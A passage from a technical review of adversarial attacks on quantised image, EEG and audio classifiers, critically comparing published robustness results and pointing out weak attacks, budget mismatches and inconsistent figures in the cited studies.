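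ZOO did even worse on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. It changed none of the images, so the network's 87.5% accuracy under attack is just its clean accuracy. Images that ZOO made on the full-precision network lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy to 39.6%.

The two label-only attacks, Boundary and GeoDA, reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 6.5% and 13.0%, close to the full-precision results, but they needed larger changes to the images. The average $L_2$ distance under the Boundary Attack rose from 0.19 at 32 bits to 1.38 at 8 bits. Costa and Pinto infer that inputs lie further from the decision boundary at low precision, and they cite a geometric proof that the mean distance grows as weight precision falls. Their own transfer results suggest otherwise for this network. AutoAttack images with an average $L_2$ change of 0.17 reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%, so most images have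 an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.2 that the Boundary Attack didn't find.

On the person detector, both label-only attacks left accuracy at about 91% at every precision, including 32 bits. Neither attack limited the size of the change, and with two classes any picture from the other class is a valid starting point, so the failure must come from the attacks or their settings. AutoAttack images made on the full-precision detector reduced its accuracy to 1.3% and the 8-bit version's to 2.2%.

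### Why minimum-change attacks transfer badly

The table below gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of all three versions of the network on attack images that Costa and Pinto made using the full-precision version. The average change is the reported total change per image divided by 3,072 and converted to brightness levels.

| Attack built at 32 bits | Average change (levels) | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
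| Carlini–Wagner, $L_2$ | 0.24 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.27 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.68 | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 0.004 | 0.78 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, $L_\infty$ | 1.11 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Square, ε = 0.015 | 2.76 | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| GeoDA | 3.07 | 11.0% | 66.3% | 66.2% |

DeepFool moves each image just past the boundary, here by 0.8% of the change it makes to the image, so even a slight shift of the boundary can undo the attack. If rounding shifts the boundary as often one way as the other, about half of the images should regain their correct label. That would give an accuracy of 47% for the 16-bit CIFAR-10 network and 49% for the 16-bit person detector. Costa and Pinto measured 46.1% and 49.9%. But the 16-bit coffee classifier's accuracy was only 8.0%, perhaps because rounding hardly moved its boundary.

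At 8 bits, rounding the input also erases most of DeepFool's changes, which average about a quarter of a brightness level. The 78.4% is therefore weak evidence of the 8-bit network's accuracy under an attack designed for it.

AutoAttack limits the size of a change but doesn't minimise it. Its budget of 0.004 is just over one brightness level, so a change that uses the full budget survives the rounding. GeoDA transferred badly even though it changed the images about four times as much as AutoAttack did, because it also tries to finish on the boundary. Square stops at the first wrong label, which may be why it transferred less well than AutoAttack despite its larger changes. The $L_\infty$ version of Carlini–Wagner is the exception among minimum-change attacks. It ran for only ten steps, probably too few to shrink its changes to the minimum.

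### A gradient similarity of zero

Costa and Pinto also attribute the poor transfer to gradients that point in different directions. They converted the quantised networks back to floating point and compared their input gradients with those of the original networks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the coffee classifier, the similarity was 0.99 at both 16 and 8 bits. For the CIFAR-10 network and the person detector, it was 0.00 at both bit widths.

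Zero similarity between the gradients of the 32-bit and 16-bit networks is hard to believe. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, so the converted weights should be almost identical to the originals. If the gradients were at right angles, a small step along one of them would affect the other network little more than random noise does. Yet AutoAttack images transferred to the 16-bit CIFAR-10 network almost perfectly, and under PGD the accuracy curves of the two versions coincide over the whole range Costa and Pinto tested. The coffee classifier has the opposite mismatch, since its gradients agree almost completely but accuracy on DeepFool images rose from 2.3% at 32 bits to 40.6% at 8 bits.

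The near-zero cosine similarities may come from the measurement. If the softmax is saturated, the comparison is mostly between arithmetic errors, and the similarity would be near zero however alike the networks are. Saturation might also explain the many zeros in the 32-bit network's estimated gradient. A fault in the conversion to floating point could also make the similarity near zero. Comparing the gradients of the logit gap instead of the loss would help to distinguish saturation from a conversion fault. Until someone does that, the transfer results are better evidence about these networks than the cosine similarity is.

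### The same classifiers with defences

Costa and Pinto also quantised networks after PGD adversarial training with a budget of two brightness levels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under transferred AutoAttack was 69.3% at 32 bits and 73.2% at 8 bits. Under the transferred $L_\infty$ version of Carlini–Wagner, it was 2.0% and 18.0%. These gaps between 32 and 8 bits are larger than on the undefended network. They could reflect extra robustness or worse transfer. Costa and Pinto did not run a gradient attack through simulated rounding, which would have distinguished these explanations.

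At 8 bits, the adversarially trained person detector has an accuracy of 78.5% without an attack and 81.4% under AutoAttack. These figures can't both refer to the same images, because an attack can't raise accuracy on a fixed set of images if it is allowed to leave them unchanged.

Feature Squeezing, a defence that reduces an image's colour depth and smooths it before classification, raised the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 9.8% to 70.6%. Costa and Pinto made the attack images without the defence in place, so the 70.6% applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about it.

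### Copying an 8-bit classifier through its labels

Huckelberry and colleagues assumed an attacker with much less access, who has the device temporarily, feeds it images in place of the camera's signal, and sees only the output label. They sent 50,000 images once to an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier and trained larger surrogate networks on the labels. The surrogates agreed with the target on 82.7% to 83.8% of inputs. Adversarial images crafted on a surrogate with PGD (ε = 8/255) cut the target's accuracy on 1,000 test images from 85.3% to 38.0%, and those crafted with FGSM cut it to 50.0%.

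The queries took half an hour on the fastest of three boards and 3.4 hours on the slowest. The $L_\infty$ version of Square would need an estimated 9.3 to 67.8 hours for the same 1,000 images. This saves time, but the attacker had an advantage that would be rare in practice, since the query images came from the target's own training set.

The attack by Huckelberry and colleagues reduced accuracy by similar amounts at both precisions, which doesn't support their claim that it is specific to quantised hardware. It cut the full-precision version's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, a drop of 44.6 points, compared with 47.3 for the 8-bit version. With 1,000 images, a gap of 2.2 points between two accuracies is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. They also report that the examples transfer equally well to both precisions, as one would expect of an attack that uses only labels,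 not the rounding.

Huckelberry and colleagues base the claim on a comparison with other attacks. At full precision, Square leaves 6.1% accuracy and their attack leaves 40.2%, while at 8 bits Square leaves 82.3% and theirs 38.0%. The order reverses because Square becomes much weaker, while their attack hardly changes. The Square figures also come from Costa and Pinto, who trained their own networks and used a budget of 0.015, about half of 8/255. Huckelberry and colleagues left out Costa and Pinto's transfer results, in which Square left 29.9% and AutoAttack 9.8% with an eighth of the budget Huckelberry and colleagues used. Those attacks needed the full-precision twin, which an attacker with only the device wouldn't have, so a comparison with them would also have been uneven. Isolating the effect of quantisation would require running every attack on the same pair of networks at the same ε.

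PGD on the surrogate lowered an 8-bit person detector's accuracy from 86.1% to 75.7%, and FGSM lowered it to 73.4%. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-class problem has a simpler decision boundary that is harder to cross. However, Costa and Pinto's transferred AutoAttack reduced a detector for the same task to 2.2% accuracy at a much smaller perturbation budget. Huckelberry and colleagues' attacks were probably weak because their surrogates scored at most 72.0% on the task, well below the target's accuracy.

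### A matched comparison on brain signals

The cleanest comparison of 32 and 8 bits uses electrical brain signals (EEG) rather than images. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) attacked classifiers that guess from EEG which of four movements a person is imagining. They varied only the compression, keeping the data, networks and attack the same. They trained two small convolutional networks on recordings from nine people, with three training runs each, and averaged the runs for each person before any statistical test.

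The attack was PGD with 20 steps and five random restarts. For the 8-bit versions, it ran through simulated rounding, so it aimed at the quantised network itself. At ε = 0.005 on standardised signals, the results were:

| Network | Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 32-bit | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, quantisation-aware training | 57.45% | 22.52% |
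| ShallowConvNet | 32-bit | 57.73% | 42.39% |
| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.60% | 42.08% |

To measure transfer, Rehman and Shafique compare the damage from a transferred attack with the damage from a direct one:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{direct}}}$$

All three accuracies are the target network's. A transfer efficiency (TE) of 1 means that the transferred attack lowers accuracy as much as the direct one. PGD examples made on the 32-bit EEGNet reduced the 8-bit EEGNet's accuracy to 22.78%, so the TE is (57.42 − 22.78)/(57.42 − 22.57) = 0.994. The TE from the 8-bit network to the 32-bit one is 0.997. The two networks' gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.998, which makes Costa and Pinto's zero for a 16-bit network seem even stranger.

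Transfer efficiency can also be used to detect a failed direct attack, since a value far above 1 means that the direct attack needs fixing. For Square on Costa and Pinto's 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, it is (87.5 − 29.9)/(87.5 − 82.3), or about 11. The measure is less useful when both attacks reduce accuracy to its floor, because the ratio then approaches 1 however well the two networks' gradients agree.

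Rehman and Shafique also deleted 70% of EEGNet's weights. This version's accuracy under PGD was 24.0%, the highest of all the EEGNet versions. They rightly don't call it robust, since its clean accuracy was only 26.0%, about what guessing gives with four classes.

To check the attack's strength, the study ran PGD for 10, 20 and 50 steps, which gave identical accuracy in a pilot test, and confirmed that PGD was at least as strong as FGSM at all four budgets. It used no gradient-free attack, though the close match between direct and transferred results makes severe gradient masking unlikely. The study also ran the rounded networks on a small commercial computer for embedded AI. The computer's predictions agreed with the simulation's on about 97% to 98% of inputs for EEGNet and 95% for ShallowConvNet, with and without an attack. That test used one training run, and the device used 32-bit arithmetic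 for some operations, so it wasn't a fully integer deployment.

Results from two small networks for brain signals are not enough to establish what happens with photographs. But the same experimental design could be applied directly to images, and neither Costa and Pinto nor Huckelberry and colleagues ran a direct gradient attack on an 8-bit network.

### ImageNet at 2 to 8 bits

The 2023 benchmark by Xiao and colleagues covers lower precisions and a harder task. They quantised four ImageNet architectures with three training methods (DoReFa, PACT and LSQ) at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits, and reported results mainly for ResNet-18. They attacked the models with FGSM, PGD in three norms and AutoAttack, each at a small, medium and large budget. Their worst-case accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack.

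Xiao and colleagues conclude that lower-bit networks are more robust to attacks. Their results mostly follow that order, but the accuracies are very low. At the small budget, full-precision ResNet-18 kept 1.30% accuracy and the best 2-bit version kept 5.55%. At the middle and large budgets, every version fell to zero. The LSQ networks did better than others under FGSM and PGD but were vulnerable to AutoAttack, so a test that stopped at PGD would have overstated their robustness.

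A four-point advantage at a single small budget would not justify choosing a 2-bit network, given its other losses. At 2 bits, clean accuracy fell from 71.1% to between 62.3% and 66.0%, and average accuracy on 15 ordinary kinds of image damage, such as blur and snow, fell from 32.8% to between 23.3% and 26.4%. The 2-bit PACT network failed to train at all.

### Patches across bit-widths

An adversarial patch is a small area of an image that the attacker may fill with any colours, leaving the rest unchanged. The attack is limited by the patch's area rather than by ε. A 6 × 6 pixel patch covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image. Its colours can differ from the original by hundreds of brightness levels, so rounding to 8 bits can hardly erase it.

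*Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2024) tested patches made on 32-bit networks against versions with fewer bits. With LAVAN, a method that optimises a visible patch over many images and positions, a 6 × 6 patch fooled the 32-bit ResNet-56 on 86.4% of CIFAR-10 images, the 8-bit version on 83.2% and the 2-bit version on 73.1%. Moving the patch by 18 pixels in each direction lowered the 2-bit rate only to 70.1%. Patches also worked on other architectures, and one made on a 32-bit ResNet-20 fooled a 2-bit VGG-19 on 70.2% of images.

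On ImageNet, lower precision made more difference. One LAVAN patch fooled the 32-bit ResNet-34 on 98.1% of images, the 5-bit version on 64.9% and the 2-bit version on 52.3%. However, all these patches were optimised on the 32-bit network. An attacker with access to the 2-bit network could optimise a patch on it and would probably fool it on more images.

The 2024 study also includes ordinary PGD attacks. At budgets between 0.01 and 0.02, the networks with fewer bits kept more accuracy than the full-precision one. At 0.04, or about ten brightness levels, accuracy was close to zero for all of them.

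*TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026) proposed a defence against this kind of transfer. It trains one set of weights to work at several bit-widths, includes patched images in the training, and penalises similarity between the network's internal features or input gradients at different bit-widths. On CIFAR-10, LAVAN's success rate at 2 bits was 26.2% against the defended networks, compared with 39.7% against networks trained on patches alone. For patches unlike those in training, the rates were 27.3% and 65.3% respectively. The defence should be judged against patches optimised on the defended network at its deployed bit-width, because an attacker who can do that doesn't need transfer.

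*TriQDef* also shows that the cosine between two networks' gradients can be a poor guide to transfer. The cosine between the 32-bit network and its 2- to 5-bit versions was only about 0.05, but patches still transferred well. The gradients' edges and textures were much more alike, and Guesmi and colleagues argue that this similarity makes the patch transfer. A patch is also optimised using gradients from many images and positions, while the cosine compares two networks at one input at a time.

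Some of the patch figures need reconciling before anyone relies on them. For GAP, another patch attack, both papers report a 95.71% success rate on a 32-bit VGG network. The 2024 paper identifies the network as VGG-19 and reports 52.04% at 8 bits, 48.90% at 4 and 64.24% at 2. The 2026 paper identifies it as VGG-16 and reports 64.24% at 8 bits, 52.04% at 4 and 48.90% at 2. The 2-bit network is therefore the most vulnerable quantised version in the 2024 paper but the least vulnerable in the 2026 paper. The 2024 paper also gives two success rates for LAVAN on 2-bit VGG-19 with the same patch size, 77.2% in one table and 91.0% in another. *TriQDef* lists the values 53.4 and 37.1 for networks trained on patches as attack success rates in one table and as accuracies in another. The LAVAN results for ResNet-56 match in both papers.

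Success rates also don't show how much clean accuracy is lost to quantisation. In the 2026 paper, ResNet-56 has a clean accuracy of 89.4% at 32 bits and 78.2% at 2 bits. If the success rates count only images that the network first classified correctly, accuracy under the patch attack is about 12% at 32 bits and 21% at 2 bits. The 2-bit network would then be about 9 points more accurate than the 32-bit network under attack, but it is about 11 points less accurate on clean images.

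### Which differences survive a strong attack

The next table shows the most informative results at each bit-width. Accuracies are comparable only within a column, because the networks, images and budgets differ between columns.

| Bits | Costa and Pinto: CIFAR-10 accuracy, transferred AutoAttack | Xiao and colleagues: ImageNet accuracy, all attacks, small budget | Guesmi and colleagues: CIFAR-10 success rate, transferred LAVAN patch |
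|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.1% | 1.30% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 8.0% | – | – |
| 8 | 9.8% | 1.36–1.50% | 83.2% |
| 6 | – | 1.11–1.94% | – |
| 4 | – | 1.78–4.03% | 76.2% |
| 2 | – | 3.73–5.55% | 73.1% |

Quantising to 16 bits gives no meaningful gain in accuracy under attack. At 8 bits, undefended classifiers keep at most a few points more than their full-precision versions, and the true gain may be smaller. The 2.7-point gap on CIFAR-10 comes from an attack built for the 32-bit network, and when Rehman and Shafique attacked 8-bit networks directly, accuracy was slightly lower than at 32 bits. The 82.3% under direct Square and the 78.4% under transferred DeepFool come from weak attacks and should not be reported as the robustness of an 8-bit classifier.

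Networks quantised to between 2 and 4 bits keep a small advantage on ImageNet at the smallest perturbation budget but lose it at larger ones. Adversarial patches made on a 32-bit network also work somewhat less often on these low-bit networks. Neither result rules out a better attack made directly on the low-bit network. At 1 bit, apparent robustness of up to 78% on CIFAR-10 disappeared when PGD++ rescaled the logits.

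Quantisation therefore doesn't protect an ordinary image classifier against an attacker who has the model or its full-precision version. Whether it protects adversarially trained networks is still an open question, because the gaps there are larger and come only from transferred attacks. Rounding can hinder an attacker who has only the device and its scores, as the direct Square results show. But that attacker can instead use the surrogate attack by Huckelberry and colleagues, which needs an average of 50 queries per image when attacking 1,000 images.

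## Attacking audio classifiers

PGD, Square and the other attacks work on any list of numbers, so they run on audio as well as images. But when a classifier converts recordings into spectrograms, an attack on the spectrogram may produce one that no recording could have. Perturbation budgets also need rethinking, because a change that nobody notices in loud speech can be obvious in a quiet recording.

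### From waveform to features

The waveform is the list of sound samples, usually scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, use a typical conversion for audio with 16,000 samples a second:

1. Cut the waveform into overlapping frames of 400 samples (25 milliseconds), with a new frame starting every 160 samples.
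2. Apply a Fourier transform to each frame, which gives the energy and phase of each frequency. Keep the energy and discard the phase.
3. Add up the energies in 64 mel bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly like human hearing.
4. Take the logarithm of each band's energy.

The result is a log-mel spectrogram with about 6,400 numbers for one second of sound. Some classifiers apply another transform to each frame and keep only the first dozen or so values, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). Others take the waveform directly as input.

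An attack that changes the spectrogram directly can produce one that no waveform has. Neighbouring frames share 240 of their 400 samples, so a change to the waveform usually affects two or three frames at once, while an attack on the spectrogram can change a single frame. Step 2 also turns 16,000 samples into about 51,000 energies, so most combinations of energies match no waveform. The mel bands reduce the number of values to below 16,000. A waveform that produces a given small change in the bands may then exist, but it can differ from the original by far more than the budget allows.

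Because the spectrogram is logarithmic, a single ε allows much larger changes to the waveform in loud bands than in quiet ones, which makes spectrogram and waveform perturbations hard to compare. Raising a band's log energy by 0.1 increases its amplitude by about 5%. That adds about 0.0026 to the waveform in a band with an average amplitude of 0.05, but only 0.000026 in a band with a hundredth of that amplitude.

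Combining several kinds of features creates another problem, because an attack can alter them independently even though they would change together in a real recording. For example, *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal, 2020) joins some of its spectrograms to a chart of the recording's harmonies.

### Attacking the waveform through the features

*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) states that the spectrogram and MFCC steps are not differentiable, so gradient attacks don't directly apply. Later work computed gradients by rebuilding the steps in software that tracks them. Splitting the audio into frames, the Fourier transform and the sum over mel bands are linear. If a frequency has components $a$ and $b$, its energy is $a^2+b^2$, whose derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $2a$ and $2b$. The logarithm of an energy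 $E$ has derivative $1/E$. The chain rule combines these derivatives into a gradient for each sample of the waveform.

Nearly silent bands can dominate the gradient, because the slope of the logarithm is a million at an energy of 0.000001. Adding a small constant to the energy before taking the logarithm limits the slope. Some code instead replaces every energy below a floor with the floor, which makes the slope zero, so the attack gets no gradient from those bands. Backward pass differentiable approximation avoids this by computing the gradient from a smoother function.

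A white-box attack on the waveform then has three steps:

1. Rebuild the feature step and check that it gives the same values as the classifier's own code.
2. Run PGD on the sound samples, with gradients that pass through the features and a valid range of −1 to 1.
3. Save the result as a 16-bit recording and classify it with the original software.

A tester who has attacked the features can try to convert them back to sound, as Alzantot and colleagues suggested for MFCCs. The features don't include the phase, so the conversion has to estimate it or take it from the original recording. The tester then measures how far the new waveform is from the original, recomputes its features and classifies it again. Only a recording that is within the waveform budget and still gets the wrong label counts as a success.

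### Budgets in samples and decibels

The most common audio budget is an $L_\infty$ limit on the waveform. An ε of 0.002 lets each sample move by up to 65 of the 32,768 steps between zero and full volume in a 16-bit recording, almost exactly the budget of the hypothetical keyword spotter described earlier. How loud that sounds depends on the recording. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the two levels in decibels:

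$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}{\mathrm{RMS}(\delta)}$$

The root-mean-square (RMS) level is the square root of the average squared sample. If every sample moves by the full 0.002, the change has an RMS level of 0.002. For speech with an RMS level of 0.05, the SNR is $20\log_{10} 25$, or about 28 dB. For speech with an RMS level of 0.005, it is only about 8 dB, so the same ε produces noise that is faint behind the louder speech but prominent behind the quieter speech.

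A tester can fix the SNR instead and give each recording its own budget. At 30 dB, the recording with a level of 0.05 gets a budget of 0.0016 and the quieter one gets 0.00016. This works badly for a "silence" class, whose recordings get almost no budget. Pauses also distort the SNR. If a word fills 0.4 seconds of a one-second clip and the rest is silent, the SNR measured over the whole clip is 4 dB lower than the SNR measured only during the word. Noise is also easier to hear in the silent part.

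*Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) measures only the level of the added sound, $20\log_{10}\mathrm{RMS}(\delta)$. This makes sense for the paper's attack, which looks for one sound that fools the classifier when added to many different recordings. The untargeted version succeeded more than 83% of the time. But a reader can't tell from the level alone whether a listener would notice the added sound in a particular recording.

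A loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in frequency and time, and some attacks use this to set limits on the changes they make. They estimate how much energy they can add at each frequency and moment before a listener hears it, and penalise anything above that. This allows more change under a loud vowel than in a pause. The estimate depends on a model of hearing and on playback volume, so a listening test is still useful.

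The tester also has to state whether ε applies before or after the classifier adjusts the volume. If the classifier scales a recording from a level of 0.05 to 1, it also scales a change of 0.002 to 0.04.

### The 2018 genetic attack

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses class probabilities instead of gradients. It starts with many copies of a recording, each with random noise in the lowest 8 bits of some 16-bit samples. In each round, it favours copies with a higher probability for the attacker's chosen word, mixes pairs of them to make new copies and adds a little more noise. It stops when the classifier returns the chosen word, or after 500 rounds.

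One targeted attack was tested on 500 Speech Commands recordings of ten words, against a classifier with about 90% accuracy. The goal was to make the classifier label each recording as each of the nine other words. The attack succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts and took a median of 37 seconds. An untargeted version always succeeded, so accuracy on the attacked recordings was 0%.

Twenty-three people then labelled 1,500 of the successful recordings. They heard the original word 89% of the time, the attacker's word 0.6% of the time and something else 9.4% of the time. Alzantot and colleagues don't give an error rate for unaltered recordings, so part of the 9.4% may be ordinary mishearing. Limiting the attack to the lowest 8 bits still permits changes of up to 255 steps, or 0.0078, which is about four times the 0.002 budget.

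### White-box attacks on spoken words

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, attacked classifiers of the ten spoken digits through a differentiable mel spectrogram. Their defence, AudioPure, adds a little noise to the waveform and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic sound. They also tried a diffusion model that cleans the spectrogram. The black-box attack, FAKEBOB, estimates gradients from scores and may use about 40,000 queries per recording. Accuracies were:

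| Classifier | No attack | PGD, 10 steps, $L_\infty$ | PGD, 100 steps, $L_\infty$ | PGD, 100 steps, $L_2$ | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 86% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 89% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| Spectrogram cleaning | 99% | 92% | 71% | 49% | – |

The $L_\infty$ budget was 0.002. A test with ten PGD steps would have overstated the accuracy of the adversarially trained classifier by 15 points and that of spectrogram cleaning by 21. Adversarial training had also used ten-step PGD examples, so a ten-step test was especially weak against that classifier.

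The attack budgets may explain the adversarially trained classifier's lower $L_2$ accuracy, which Wu and colleagues see as a sign that adversarial training copes poorly with unfamiliar attacks. Their $L_2$ budget is 0.253, which is the $L_2$ length of a change that moves all 16,000 samples by the full $L_\infty$ budget of 0.002. The $L_2$ budget therefore permits every change that the $L_\infty$ budget permits, and many others. Accuracy under the best $L_2$ attack can't be higher than under the best $L_\infty$ attack, even if the classifier handles both norms equally well.

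AudioPure's 84% accuracy under attack is more credible than many claims for defences that clean the input, because Wu and colleagues computed gradients through the cleaning, averaged them over its random noise and found that accuracy levelled off after about 70 attack steps. But PGD was their only white-box attack, and a different loss or attack could still lower the figure.

*Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) reports attacks with a budget of 0.01, five times as large, on a transformer that recognised 98.37% of Speech Commands recordings. FGSM reduced accuracy to 91.12% and ten-step PGD reduced it to 54.35%. The attack settings are a likely reason PGD did so much worse than in the tests on spoken digits. Its step size equals ε, so if it starts from the clean recording, each sample can differ from its original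 value only by −0.01, 0 or 0.01, and the attack can repeatedly jump over an adversarial example. The classifiers and words also differ between the two studies, but 54.35% is weak evidence of robustness until someone repeats the attack with smaller steps.

The paper's own attack left accuracy at 3.42% and took less than 7 milliseconds per recording. It encodes the sound with a neural audio codec, changes the codec's internal values and decodes the result. It limits those values but not the waveform, so the 3.42% isn't directly comparable with the PGD result. Passing recordings through the codec without any adversarial change would show how many of the errors come from the codec itself.

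### Attacks on environmental sounds

Researchers working on everyday sounds have often attacked spectrograms directly. *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports fooling rates above 90% for image-style networks trained on spectrograms. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps, using six networks on ESC-50 and on UrbanSound8K, which has 8,732 recordings of city sounds in 10 classes. They trained the networks on FGSM examples and attacked the spectrograms with five white-box methods and one black-box method.

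After adversarial training, attacks needed changes 1.4 to 2.9 times as large to achieve the same success, but clean accuracy fell by 7 to 25 points on ESC-50 and by 9 to 29 on UrbanSound8K. With no limit on the size of the changes, the attacks again reached a fooling score above 0.9. That score is an area under a curve (AUC) of attack success, so it can't be converted into top-1 accuracy. The attacks changed spectrograms, so the results also don't show how much louder an attacker would have to make a sound.

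Attacks on the waveform looked weaker in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), where they lowered performance by 30% on average. Multiplying the attacked recording by a small random number restored the correct label. The study concludes that adversarial waveforms don't survive any further disturbance, but its evidence covers only attacks that didn't account for changes in volume. An attacker could account for them by averaging gradients over many volumes, as attacks on randomised image defences do.

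### A filter as an adversarial example

*Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) limits the attack on the spectrogram to changes that resemble real changes in sound. The attack multiplies each frequency band by a fixed factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for the whole recording, much as a different microphone or room might. If the factors apply to energy, an ε of 0.5 allows changes from 3 dB quieter to 1.8 dB louder. The attack matches a real filter only if the multiplication comes before the logarithm, because a volume change adds a constant to the log energy.

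The attacker controls only 64 or 128 numbers, one per band. Dettmer and colleagues nevertheless found that two pretrained networks, PaSST and CNN14, lost much of their accuracy on ESC-50, Speech Commands and NSynth (305,979 musical instrument notes). They trained five copies of each network per dataset. A version of PGD beat random search for every combination of network and dataset except CNN14 on NSynth.

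At ε = 1, the attacker can silence the recording by setting every factor to zero. All inputs then get the same label, as with plain grey images, and that label would be right for only 2% of ESC-50. Neither PGD nor random search reliably found this attack, so the measured accuracies at large ε are too high.

The update rule may be part of the reason. The attack decides whether to raise a band by adding up the band's gradients over time, whereas the exact calculation first multiplies each gradient by the band's original energy at that moment. Suppose the gradients at two moments are 1 and −0.5 and the energies are 0.1 and 0.9. The attack raises the band because the plain sum is 0.5, but it should lower the band because the exact sum is 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35.

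Dettmer and colleagues also trained PaSST on filtered examples, using a separate network for each of ten values of ε. This raised accuracy under the filter attack on all three datasets, even when the training ε was small, but slightly lowered clean accuracy. Training took up to ten times as long. They tested these networks with the same filter attack, which is weak at large ε, so the accuracy they measured there may be too high for these networks too.

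### Compressed and binary audio models

*Countering Acoustic Adversarial Attacks in Microphone-equipped Smart Home Devices* (Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues, 2020) tested small networks on ten spoken commands plus "unknown" and "silence", and on 19 kinds of background sound. Each network took either the waveform or a log-mel spectrogram as input. The attacks were FGSM, 20-step PGD and a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's output scores.

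Reported error rates reach 100%, most clearly for PGD at ε = 0.1, apparently on uncompressed networks. If the speech has a level of 0.05, a change that uses this whole budget is 6 dB louder than the speech, so total failure is unsurprising. At the same ε, waveforms made to fool one network caused error rates of 65% to 99% on the others, including when one network took waveforms and the other took spectrograms. Random noise of the same loudness might also cause many of these errors.

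To test low precision, Sourav Bhattacharya and colleagues rounded a waveform network to 16, 8 and 4 bits after training and attacked each version at ε = 0.001. The 16-bit version behaved like the original, while the 8-bit and 4-bit versions made more errors. The researchers conclude that stronger rounding makes networks more vulnerable, which goes against the idea that rounding protects a classifier. But rounding without retraining can also reduce clean accuracy, particularly at 4 bits, so some of the extra errors may not come from the attack. Subtracting each version's clean error rate from its error rate under attack would separate the two effects.

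The paper also proposes a defence that adds random noise to the weights of a compressed network and averages several runs. It did well against FGSM but less well against PGD at larger perturbation budgets. The paper attributes the defence's resilience partly to randomness that makes gradients hard to estimate, so a convincing test would average the gradients over many draws of the noise.

In one experiment with real loudspeakers, one speaker played 128 spoken commands and another played the adversarial sound 15 dB below them. Untargeted attacks caused 11% to 31% of the commands to be misrecognised when the commands were close to the microphone and the attacker was across the room, and 77% to 98% when the positions were reversed. But distance alone had raised the error rate to between 17% and 62%. Because the attacker's speaker was silent in that baseline, the experiment can't separate the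 effect of the attack from that of ordinary noise. Targeted attacks succeeded at most 34% of the time.

Bulat, Kossaifi and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive Tensorization*, compare full-precision and binary networks on Speech Commands waveforms. Their defence randomly drops parts of a compressed form of the weights each time the network runs. The table gives accuracy at the strongest setting they tried on audio:

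| Network | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.008 | FGSM, ε = 0.032 | FGSM, ε = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.8% | 33.0% | 14.9% | 7.6% |
| Binary | 88.0% | 12.2% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Full precision with defence | 88.1% | 61.0% | 44.2% | 35.7% |
| Binary with defence | 83.2% | 56.0% | 40.2% | 30.5% |

All the audio attacks take a single step, so these accuracies are loose upper bounds on accuracy under attack. In Bulat and colleagues' image experiments, at the same defence setting and a budget of eight brightness levels, the full-precision CIFAR-10 network kept 69.9% accuracy under single-step FGSM but 28.1% under multi-step PGD. The accuracy of the defended audio networks might fall just as far under PGD.

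The undefended rows are more informative about the effect of precision. Poor gradients through the rounding step would normally make a binary network look more robust than it is, but this one had lower accuracy than the full-precision network at every ε. This is reasonable evidence that storing the network in single bits did not protect it, though a stronger attack might reduce both networks' accuracy to zero.

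### Certified accuracy for sound

Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, also works for audio. Park and colleagues show that the certificate covers changes to whichever representation receives the noise, the waveform or the log-mel spectrogram. On ESC-50, with the same noise setting of 0.02, 65.53% of clips were correctly classified and certified with waveform noise, and 68.42% with spectrogram noise. The higher figure isn't evidence of a more robust classifier, because an $L_2$ distance between spectrograms doesn't correspond to a fixed distance between waveforms. The gap is also no larger than the variation between training runs and test folds.

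At each noise setting in the waveform tests, the median certified radius was the same for Speech Commands and ESC-50. At the lowest setting, 0.0025, it was 0.007996, about 3.2 times the noise setting. This is the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify at a 0.1% chance of error, so the median reflects the number of votes more than the datasets.

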